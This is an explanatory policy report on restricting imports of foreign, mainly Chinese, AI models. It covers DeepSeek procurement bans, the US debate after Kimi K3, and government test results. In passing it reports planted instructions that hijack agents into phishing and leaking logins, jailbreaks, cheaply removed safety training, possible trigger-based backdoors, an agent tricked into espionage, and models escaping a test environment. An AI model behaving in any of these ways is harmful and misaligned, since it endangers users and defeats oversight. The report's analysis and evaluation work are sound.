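# Restricting imports of foreign AI models as a safety measure

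## What is being imported, and which dangers could a restriction address?

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. Developers train a model by running it on huge amounts of text, code or images and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. Training the most advanced models takes so much computing power that only companies in the United States and China do it regularly. American organisations released 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese ones 35, while no other country managed more than eight, according to Stanford figures quoted in the National Law Review. Other countries mostly import their models, and Americans also import Chinese ones because they are cheap and often free to download. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, puts the Chinese share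 of global AI workloads at 1 per cent in late 2024 and 30 per cent a year later.

Several governments have responded with import restrictions or are considering them. An import restriction is any rule that bars, taxes or sets conditions on the domestic supply or use of a foreign model, whether or not it acts at a border. A government imposes import restrictions on foreign models used in its own country, whereas it imposes export controls to keep foreigners from getting technology that comes from its country. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes one such export control, a US Commerce Department rule on AI chip sales.

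Whether an import restriction makes anyone safer depends on how the model arrives and on where the harm starts.

### Three routes into a country

With hosted access from abroad, the model stays on the developer's computers. A user types into an app, or a company's software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and only the prompts and answers cross the border. The developer can read the prompts, change the model at any time, and cut off a customer.

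Some developers instead publish their models' weights as files. Anyone with suitable computers can run and modify these open-weight models, and the developer can neither see this nor stop it. Graham Webster points out in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that even a formal withdrawal would have no practical effect, because copies would remain online. A domestic cloud company can also run the downloaded weights and sell access to them, so a customer in Ohio can use a Chinese model through an API without sending anything to China.

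Chinese open-weight models are only partly open. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that Chinese developers who publish weights still withhold their training data, the methods they use to prepare it, and their training code. People who download a model therefore get its weights but little information about how it was trained.

The remaining route is through another company's product. A firm takes an open-weight model, trains it further and sells the result, called a derivative model, under its own name. K2 Think, a reasoning model from the United Arab Emirates, started from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, and Singapore's SEA-LION also switched to a Qwen base. The National Law Review puts Qwen's share of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, at roughly 40 per cent, while *America's Open-Model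 Paradox*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia, cites a count of 69 per cent for February 2026. On either figure, many people must be using a Chinese model without knowing it.

A foreign model can shape a domestic one even when none of its weights enter the country. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones without objection, but distilling a competitor's model is disputed. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported industrial-scale attempts at this in October 2026, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. In the other direction, Sequoia describes Western laboratories using Chinese models as teachers. A model trained this way may pick up the teacher's habits, but it contains no foreign file that a rule could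 name.

Hardly any foreign AI models pass through customs. The U.S. Customs Service (1998), in *Internet; Importation; General Note 16(b), HTSUS*, told a Pittsburgh company that software arriving over the internet owed no duty, because the American tariff schedule does not count telecommunications transmissions as goods. It had cited the same principle to a publisher who wanted to send a newspaper from Mongolia as a computer file and print it in the United States. In 2015 a US appeals court took a similar view of a statute on unfair imports. It held that "articles" means material things, and observed that nobody can intercept an electronic transmission at a port of entry, as the *Federal Circuit Patent Bulletin* reports. A foreign model does pass through customs when it is inside a phone or a robot, but officers then inspect the device. A restriction on models therefore has to bind somebody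 inside the country, such as an app store, a cloud company, a government purchasing office or the user.

Chinese officials have had to distinguish between the same routes when regulating exports. In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on some advanced AI technology. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, explains that under the draft, a foreign customer who calls a model in China through an API uses the model but does not receive the technology, so no controlled export takes place. Handing over the weights is an export, even if the developer keeps the intellectual property. This distinction makes sense for a government worried about losing technology, but one worried about its citizens' data would consider the API riskier, because using it sends their prompts abroad.

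### Where the harm starts

Some harms, most plainly those involving data, arise because people in the country use the model. In 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek's app had sent users' prompts and device information to a company in Beijing without proper consent. New downloads had already stopped in February, and DeepSeek said it had blocked the transfer of prompts from 10 April (The Express Tribune, 2025). The regulator recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts already sent and appoint a representative in South Korea (Radio Free Asia, *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas*, 2025).

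This danger arises only with hosted access. A company that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers sends nothing to Beijing. Remler (2026) acknowledges this in *Red Lines*, a report on the national security risks of Chinese AI, but argues that other weaknesses come with the weights. One is susceptibility to planted instructions: an attacker hides a command in a web page or an email, and an AI agent (a model that can take actions such as sending messages or running code) reads it and carries it out. Remler reports that agents built on DeepSeek models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than their American counterparts. DeepSeek has released newer models since that measurement, so the ratio is weak evidence about the current ones, but hosting a model locally does not fix this kind of weakness.

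Insecure code written by a model can spread beyond the model's users. Its vulnerabilities end up in whatever those users ship, and code written for a start-up may later be used by a defence contractor. Hidden behaviour is a more speculative worry. A developer could in principle train a model to act normally until a particular word or date appears in its input, and a user who never supplied the trigger would see nothing wrong.

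Another danger is that a model will help users carry out attacks. Remler reports that DeepSeek-R1, the company's 2025 reasoning model, refused harmful requests about hacking less than half as often as two American models did. Refusals offer little protection once a model's weights are public. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 US cents. They did this to a closed American model through its developer's API and to an open-weight one, so the problem is not limited to foreign or open-weight models.

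Other harm reaches a country whether or not anyone there uses the model. Attacks by foreign users are the best documented kind. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked its coding agent into running an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). The victims' own choice of AI supplier made no difference. Anthropic could detect the campaign because the attackers were using hosted access. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer could have monitored them or cut them off. Remler makes this point about locally hosted Chinese models.

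Loss of control is another harm of this kind. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of a test environment it believed was isolated and reached Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards to measure how well they could hack. Woodward and Rogoyski object to press accounts of models "going rogue" and attribute the failure to people, because OpenAI had lowered the safeguards and had not isolated the environment properly. Both companies are American, but a laboratory in any country could make the same mistake and harm a victim in any country. The Atlantic Council adds that Hugging Face did its forensic analysis with a Chinese open-weight model on its own systems after hosted models had blocked the work, which is awkward for supporters of a ban.

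Theft also belongs here. A developer may keep its weights private and police its customers carefully, but neither measure restrains a thief who copies the weights and runs them elsewhere.

Finally, dependence on a foreign model is a danger even if the model works perfectly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody. Fable came back on 1 July, but Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions. Businesses in allied countries lost a working tool without notice, and most had no contractual remedy. President Macron of France warned that the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch".

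Suppliers can't switch off weights that have been downloaded, which is much of their appeal. But the weights go out of date, and the supplier decides whether to publish the next version. The Chinese draft would require export licences for the core technology of models above certain thresholds, including one of two trillion parameters (roughly, the number of weights). Open releases would get licences automatically, and weights that are already public would be unaffected, so the draft is far from a cut-off, though it would give Beijing a mechanism it could use to impose one. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, sees a commercial version of the same dependence, in which Chinese firms give the weights away and sell the services around them.

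### What a restriction acts on

Restricting imports would directly reduce harm from domestic use. If fewer people use the model, fewer prompts leave the country and less of its code ends up in other software. The restriction could also be narrower. A rule against hosting abroad would address the transfer of data while still allowing local use. A restriction would do least to prevent people from using the model to help with attacks, because somebody planning a crime will not be deterred by an import rule. Ordinary users may also ignore a ban. Gomes cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had prohibited.

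An import restriction also directly reduces dependence, by stopping firms from building on a supplier who might later cut them off. But it gives up that supply in advance, so it makes little sense as insurance unless a decent substitute exists. For most countries the substitute comes from the other producer. A government in Europe or Asia that barred Chinese models would probably rely more on American ones, and the events of June 2026 showed some of the risks of doing so.

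An import restriction cannot directly prevent harm that originates abroad. If a government had banned every OpenAI product in the spring of 2026, the ban would not have made OpenAI's test environment more secure, and the models that reached Hugging Face in July were running inside OpenAI's own tests. The ban also would not have stopped a foreign spy from using a coding agent or a thief from copying weights from a server in another country. A restriction can reduce these dangers only by changing the developer's incentives. The government can deny the developer sales, or allow them in return for better practices, and the developer then decides whether access to that market is worth the changes.

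### Testing the product without seeing the process

Regulators of ordinary goods distinguish between product standards, which govern the thing sold, and process standards, which govern how the producer makes it. The same distinction applies to AI models. A product standard governs how a model behaves, which a government can check by testing the model. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes one that would require any model, Chinese or not, to pass tests for cybersecurity, bioweapons and loss-of-control risks before entering the market. A process standard governs how a developer builds, secures and supervises its models, which a government can check only with access to the developer. An example would be a rule that companies must properly isolate unreleased models while testing their hacking skills. OpenAI would have failed to meet that standard in July 2026,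 and testing the products it had on sale would not have revealed the failure.

An importing government mostly needs product standards to address harm from use at home and process standards to address harm from abroad. Process standards are the central difficulty, because the government can test the model but usually cannot inspect the developer.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, ran DeepSeek's V4 model on benchmarks that the developer had left out of its own report. It found the model weaker on some of them than the report had suggested, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Testing is therefore useful, but neither benchmarks nor published weights show who at DeepSeek can copy the weights of an unreleased model, or whether anyone there monitors what its agents do during training. Hidden behaviour is a property of the product, but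 some of the best evidence of it would be in the training data and training code, which the developer keeps.

The developer's own government may be able to answer some questions about a model that a foreign regulator cannot. Remler reports that Chinese rules from 2022 and 2023 give the authorities access to training data and model parameters, and require developers to pass a security assessment before they offer a model to the public. He doubts that Beijing's answers would be of much use, because he thinks the assessments exist to keep AI systems loyal to the party and have little to do with safety as Western regulators understand it.

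## Which restrictions exist, and what reasons do governments give?

Most current restrictions apply only to a government's own offices and the companies that sell to them. A few apply to services offered to the public. Private companies in the United States may still download and run Chinese models, although American officials have discussed half a dozen ways to stop or discourage this, most urgently since July 2026.

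### Government computers and contractors

The American order against DeepSeek is the most detailed example of how a procurement ban works. Markwayne Mullin, Secretary of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), signed it on 24 July 2026, according to MeriTalk. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates his letter to 26 June, but most other accounts agree on July. The order took effect on signing, almost three months before DHS announced it in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, on 20 October.

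Its legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which grew out of a 2017 directive against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025) explains the procedure. An interagency council investigates a supplier and recommends action, without publishing the recommendation. The supplier has 30 days to respond. Three officials then decide separately: the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for military systems and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. A supplier that loses has 60 days to appeal to a federal court in Washington. The first order under the act, in September 2025, was against Acronis, a Swiss company, so the procedure also applies to firms from outside China.

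The DeepSeek order bars civilian agencies from buying anything from DeepSeek or its affiliates and requires them to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. The removal requirement also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", as quoted in Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). An agency that bought a chatbot from an American vendor may therefore have to remove it if the vendor built it on DeepSeek's weights. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the separate orders for military and intelligence agencies are narrower on this point and give no reasons.

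Under the regulation behind the order, published in the eCFR, other private bodies have no obligations unless they are federal contractors or subcontractors. Contractors must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they supplied a DeepSeek product to the government or used one while performing a contract, and they must ask the same about their subcontractors. If they find one, they have three business days to report it.

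An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product can request an exception by naming the product, explaining why it matters to the agency's mission or the national interest, and describing how it will reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides each request. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), the deadline was 60 days after the order was issued, which would have been around 22 September, four weeks before publication. CyberScoop instead describes a requirement to apply 60 days in advance. The Secretary must review the whole order every year.

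DHS's reasons are mostly about data. DeepSeek collects personal information when people open accounts and keeps user data on servers in China, where the authorities have wide legal powers over private companies' systems. A federal employee's prompts could be useful to Chinese intelligence. CyberScoop adds that some of the privacy concerns would apply to American models too. These are good reasons for keeping the app and the API off government computers, but they do not apply to DeepSeek's weights running on an agency's own server, which the order also appears to cover. DHS's reasons for restricting the weights are weaker. It warned that the models could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content, and that they may contain malware or other vulnerabilities. But according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), the research DHS cited for the warning about malware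 and vulnerabilities had found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which are not evidence about the weights. CAISI has evaluated DeepSeek's models, but the evidence DHS named is about the app and the servers.

The order is also narrow in that DeepSeek is the only developer it names. Under this order, a civilian agency that removes DeepSeek can replace it with Alibaba's Qwen. In September 2026, Reuters found that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

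Another federal rule deals with part of the data problem. Since 19 October the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, has required contractors to protect government data that language models process. Contractors may not train models on the data, use it for advertising or sell it. The rule names no country, so it covers misuse by American companies as well as foreign ones. But a contract clause can't stop a foreign government from compelling a company to hand over data, so the rule would not replace the DeepSeek order for hosted services.

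Parts of the US government had acted much earlier. The Pentagon began blocking DeepSeek on its networks on 28 January 2025, within days of the R1 model's release. ExecutiveBiz's *Understanding DeepSeek & What It Means for GovCons* (2025) reports that the Navy prohibited it over "potential security and ethical concerns" and that NASA followed on 31 January because of unauthorised data sharing. The Commerce Department also barred it from government devices, as did several states, including Texas, Virginia, New York and Tennessee. Nobody could have tested R1 very thoroughly in the first week, but the reasons these bodies gave concerned where the data went and did not depend on tests.

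Other governments restricted DeepSeek almost as quickly and for similar reasons. Taiwan's digital ministry told public agencies at the end of January 2025 to stop using it, citing the risk of information leaking to China. Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered its removal from federal government systems on 4 February, citing the amount of data it collects and the possibility that a foreign government could give the company directions. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it on their computers the same month (The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026)). Czechia barred its public administration from using DeepSeek in July 2025, after its national cybersecurity agency warned about Chinese access to data.

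The lack of a model test is a weak objection to banning a foreign model from government devices. Even without knowing whether a foreign service writes secure code, an employer can decide that staff shouldn't type confidential material into it. The missing evidence matters more when a government extends the ban to local copies and derivative models, or to people who don't work for the government.

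### Services offered to the public

Italy went further than these procurement bans by protecting private users as well as officials. On 30 January 2025 its data protection authority ordered the companies behind DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The companies had told the authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, a reply it called completely insufficient. The authority acted on the handling of personal data, as South Korea's privacy regulator later did, and made no finding on the model's behaviour. Like any rule on data transfers, the order did not restrict running the model's weights locally.

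China has the widest requirement in force. Any company, Chinese or foreign, that wants to provide an AI model to the Chinese public must first submit it to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and show that it complies with strict content controls. Just Security cites this rule as a precedent, arguing that China could hardly complain if the United States also required a test before release. Unlike the DeepSeek bans above, China's rule depends on how the model behaves. But the regulator checks mainly for forbidden content, so a model could pass even if it were very good at helping someone write malware.

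The standard also allows a foreign developer that meets it to offer its service, at least formally. To get off the American list, DeepSeek would have to persuade DHS that its data practices or its relationship with the Chinese state had changed, and improving its model's answers would not be enough.

### The American debate after Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model of 2.8 trillion parameters that scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost much less than comparable American models. Within a week, people in Washington were discussing a ban. Moonshot published the model's weights eleven days after the release.

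Most of the ideas had been raised before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that parts of the administration proposed several measures against Chinese open-weight models in 2025, but colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all of them. Some of those opponents had since left. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, summarising the *New York Times*, describes weeks of debate among the White House chief of staff and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce. The table lists the main options described in these accounts, Just Security and The Straits Times.

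| Option | How it would work | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List designation | The Commerce Department lists a developer, and Americans then need a licence to supply it with controlled technology | Considered in 2025 and again in July 2026; not used against Moonshot over Kimi K3 |
| Emergency economic powers | The president declares a national emergency and restricts commercial transactions involving Chinese models | Officials floated it in July 2026; not used |
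| Supply-chain rules | The Commerce Department uses its powers over domestic technology supply chains against Chinese open-weight models | Drafts circulated in 2025, then dropped |
| Liability for hosts | American companies may host a Chinese model only if they guarantee its security and accept liability for a breach | Considered in 2025, then dropped |
| Ban on cloud business | American cloud companies may not do business with the developers | Debated in summer 2026, then shelved |
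| Public disclosure | American companies must say on their websites which Chinese models they use | Under discussion in November 2026 |

The Entity List restricts what Americans may send to a foreign company, not what they may receive from one, so Just Security calls the idea of using it to keep out foreign models "puzzling". Axios's source expected a listing to cut off American access in practice, presumably because companies would not want to deal with a blacklisted developer. Experience with Zhipu, the Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, suggests that this would not always happen. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the list in January 2025, yet Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM 5.2 to analyse OpenAI's break-in in July 2026. It could do this without dealing with Zhipu because it had the model's weights.

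Making hosts liable comes closest to a safety rule, because it would give American cloud companies a reason to examine a model before offering it. But as Axios describes the 2025 version, hosts would have had to guarantee security as well as pay for breaches. No responsible company could guarantee that for any large model, American or Chinese. The proposal would probably have worked as a ban on hosting, though companies could still have run the weights themselves.

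Officials' main reason for acting also changed between 2025 and 2026, from security to copying. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. He distinguished ordinary distillation, which he called vital to open innovation, from "large-scale, covert industrial distillation". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that for companies whose copying amounted to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)).

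Moonshot denies the accusation. Just Security quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks Fable came out too late to make much difference to K3. In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and CISA issued an advisory naming six Chinese developers, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, in connection with industrial-scale distillation of American models. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

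Even if the accusation is true, it is a weak safety argument. Training a model on stolen outputs doesn't make it more dangerous to its users, and a company can take a theft complaint to the US International Trade Commission, which can block infringing imports. Copying affects safety indirectly if it lets developers with poor safeguards catch up faster, but that harm has already happened by the time anyone downloads the model.

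On 23 July the administration's CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, published a joint evaluation of K3's hacking ability, which they found to be well below that of other frontier models. The result gave little support to calls for urgent action, and officials who wanted sanctions based their case on distillation.

Bessent also gave a loosely safety-related reason, saying that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. But the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observed. The voluntary framework that the White House settled on in early August did not supply any for open models. It covers closed models before release and expressly exempts open models after release. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*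 (2026), called it the wrong tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen and said that officials were still negotiating restrictions on Chinese models separately.

By then, the stricter options had lost momentum. After protests from Silicon Valley, the administration turned to making American models more competitive, and industry officials expected nothing drastic before President Xi's visit in September. In November, Reuters reported, citing three people, that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring companies such as Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service, to disclose online that they use Chinese AI. The aim was to discourage reliance on Chinese AI without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan was making progress.

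The stated reason for disclosure is that some officials think Beijing wants American companies to become dependent on cheap models. Testing a model could not show whether they are right. But besides shaming companies, disclosure would inform the customers of derivative products. For that purpose, it would make sense to require the same notice for models from every country.

The United States has continued to tighten controls on what Chinese developers can get. On 19 November a rule took effect covering overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Some operators need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that people familiar with Zhipu and Moonshot expect delays to the companies' next models. On 23 November the Commerce Department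 added an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore and six other companies to the Entity List, citing a risk that they would divert chips. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*. These are export controls, so American companies can still use Alibaba's Qwen models as before.

### Bills and recommendations in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed both broad and narrow bans. In early 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit the import or use of Chinese AI technology altogether. A bipartisan House bill from the same period would have banned DeepSeek only on federal devices. Neither has become law.

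Representative Josh Gottheimer, one of the sponsors of that House bill, has since moved to a category ban. His China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October 2026, would bar all Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. It went to the House oversight committee. His American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, relies on testing instead. Before releasing a model, developers of the most powerful models would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations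 before deploying the model. Of the American proposals here, this comes closest to a process standard, but it is hard to see how the NSA would get the training information from a developer in Hangzhou.

Both bills are still in committee and will lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January. The Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Incoming committee chairs have promised many AI investigations, but it is unclear what they will do about Chinese models.

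On 20 November, the outgoing Republican chairs of the House China and Homeland Security committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, issued twelve recommendations after a seven-month investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They want Chinese models out of government systems, federal contract work and the sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, and they want to bar the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them. Their reasons are security flaws, copying, state-supported low prices and dependence on Beijing. They also concede that the United States lacks open-weight models that match the Chinese ones on price and performance (Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*).

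Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, had asked the Commerce Secretary for something similar in July. Cotton (2026) proposed extending the existing bans to more Chinese models and to every federal contractor. He noted that defence companies write software for the military with Cursor, whose coding agent is built on Kimi. He cited a test by the consulting firm Booz Allen to support the claim that Chinese models write more vulnerable code when the user is American. But his main argument was that Chinese weights may contain backdoors and that "auditing produces limited assurances". The House chairs likewise warned that future Chinese models may have functions that ordinary security evaluations miss.

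A good test result will not reassure anyone who accepts this argument. The argument is therefore a reasonable basis for excluding a model from weapons software, where a single hidden flaw could be disastrous and the government can afford an alternative, but a poor one for a general ban. The same uncertainty about hidden behaviour applies, to a lesser degree, to every model whose training nobody outside its developer has examined.

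### The industry letters and Anthropic's reply

American companies responded to talk of a ban with two open letters. The start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies signed the first, on 22 July. They argued that a ban would be "a tax on intelligence", raising American start-ups' costs while competitors abroad kept their access, but they accepted "proportionate safeguards". In Y Combinator's survey of founders in its network, nearly half of respondents used open-weight models in their products. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other large companies defended open weights in general, saying they may be "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security" (the Atlantic Council quotes both letters). Nvidia and most of the start-ups have a commercial interest in avoiding a ban, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and the start-ups want cheap inputs.

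OpenAI endorsed the industry's campaign, which was a little surprising. Days earlier it had been warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models, and the *New York Times* reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. OpenAI says Chinese progress is a reason for a national framework for evaluating new models and "not an argument against openness".

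Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called it the most prominent holdout. In a post Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models and said that a ban would not address his two main fears. He is most worried that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. He argues that stopping American businesses from using that government's published models would not prevent this, and that the most dangerous model might be one that nobody outside the Chinese army ever sees. His other fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems (roughly, that they will pursue aims their developers did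 not intend). He thinks open weights may well increase these risks, since nobody can withdraw them, but a ban on use by American businesses would miss the people he fears, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

He asked for three other things: tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, from any country. He said testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's agreement. He thought such an agreement might be possible for biological weapons.

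Just Security welcomes the testing proposal but is suspicious of the rest. It argues that a crackdown on distillation would let Washington ban Chinese models on unproven allegations while sparing American open-weight ones, which would indirectly remove Anthropic's main open competitors. Amodei asks for measures to deter distillation without specifying them, which leaves room for that interpretation. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from weaker Chinese competition. Amodei acknowledges this when he writes that a ban would protect American AI companies.

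Amodei's case against a ban is still good for harms that begin with an attacker or a foreign army, but it has little bearing on the harms that concern DHS and Cotton, where the user is the victim.

### When the supplier is American

An American export order did more than any other order to make other governments worry about foreign models. In June 2026, a US licensing requirement led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although no importing government had found anything wrong with them. The administration lifted the controls around the end of the month. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the episode as a standoff that affected AI politics around the world.

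American critics of Chinese AI fear the same thing from China, whose Commerce Ministry has drafted its own export controls. Cotton wants customers abroad to build on American models instead, which would let the United States "set standards, norms, and dependencies". Other governments, such as France's or South Korea's, could treat that goal as a reason to restrict American models too.

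## What can a government learn about a foreign model without the developer's help?

Outside testers can measure fairly well what a foreign model can do, and they can attack it to test its defences. But they learn almost nothing about how its developer guards the weights or supervises the model before release.

### What the tests of Chinese models found

CAISI has produced the best public evidence. Since September 2025 it has tested a series of Chinese models on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and compared their scores with those of American models. Its first and broadest evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with Anthropic's Opus 4 and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and the open-weight gpt-oss) on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI tested Kimi K3 jointly with the UK's AI Security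 Institute (UK AISI).

| Model and date of test | Ability | Help with misuse | Hijacking by planted instructions | Political bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Best US model solved over 20% more hacking and software tasks | R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak; US models answered 8% | R1-0528 was 12 times as likely to obey as US frontier models | Echoed four times as many misleading party narratives as US models |
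| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | Slightly better than DeepSeek V3.1 | Not covered | Not covered | Matched about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months behind US models | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests but no exploit-building tasks | Resisted all public attacks | Not covered |
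| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Reached step 17 of 32 in a simulated network attack; best US models averaged 28.5 | Attempted exploits and attacks when asked | Not covered | Not covered |

Tests of ability are the most reliable if the developer has not trained the model on the questions, so CAISI keeps some benchmarks private. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American models released about two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) found it closer to one released eight months earlier. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78. Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a CAISI software benchmark.

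To compare models across many benchmarks, CAISI uses a statistical method from school exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)). CAISI fits these numbers to all the results at once, then compares the Chinese models with the trend line for the best American ones. On the resulting scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 had more than twelve times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. The lag in months depends a good deal on which tasks are included, as the difference between DeepSeek's figure and CAISI's shows.

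The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only hacking. In one test, ExploitBench, models try to build attacks on known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. GLM-5.2 had scored 21 per cent on the same benchmark in CAISI's separate assessment, so a difference of a few points between two models doesn't mean much.

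The other test was an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the two best closed models six and seven times. The network had no defenders and the test did not penalise easily detected attacks, so K3's one success suggests a danger to small, poorly protected firms more than to a bank. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes UK AISI's warning, from a wider study of open-weight models, that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's best hacking abilities become available without safeguards.

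In CAISI's hijacking tests, a model works as an agent in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. CAISI hides harmful instructions in that material and counts how often the agent obeys. In the 2025 test, hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. For GLM-5.2, CAISI chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each task and hiding place, and none of the chosen attacks hijacked the agent. It then used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of these attacks than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. The weakness CAISI measured in DeepSeek's 2025 models is therefore not a fixed trait of Chinese models.

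GLM-5.2's record on misuse was mixed. CAISI gave it 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and it refused most of them, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals). But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building exploits and stated no malicious purpose, it refused none of them. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models.

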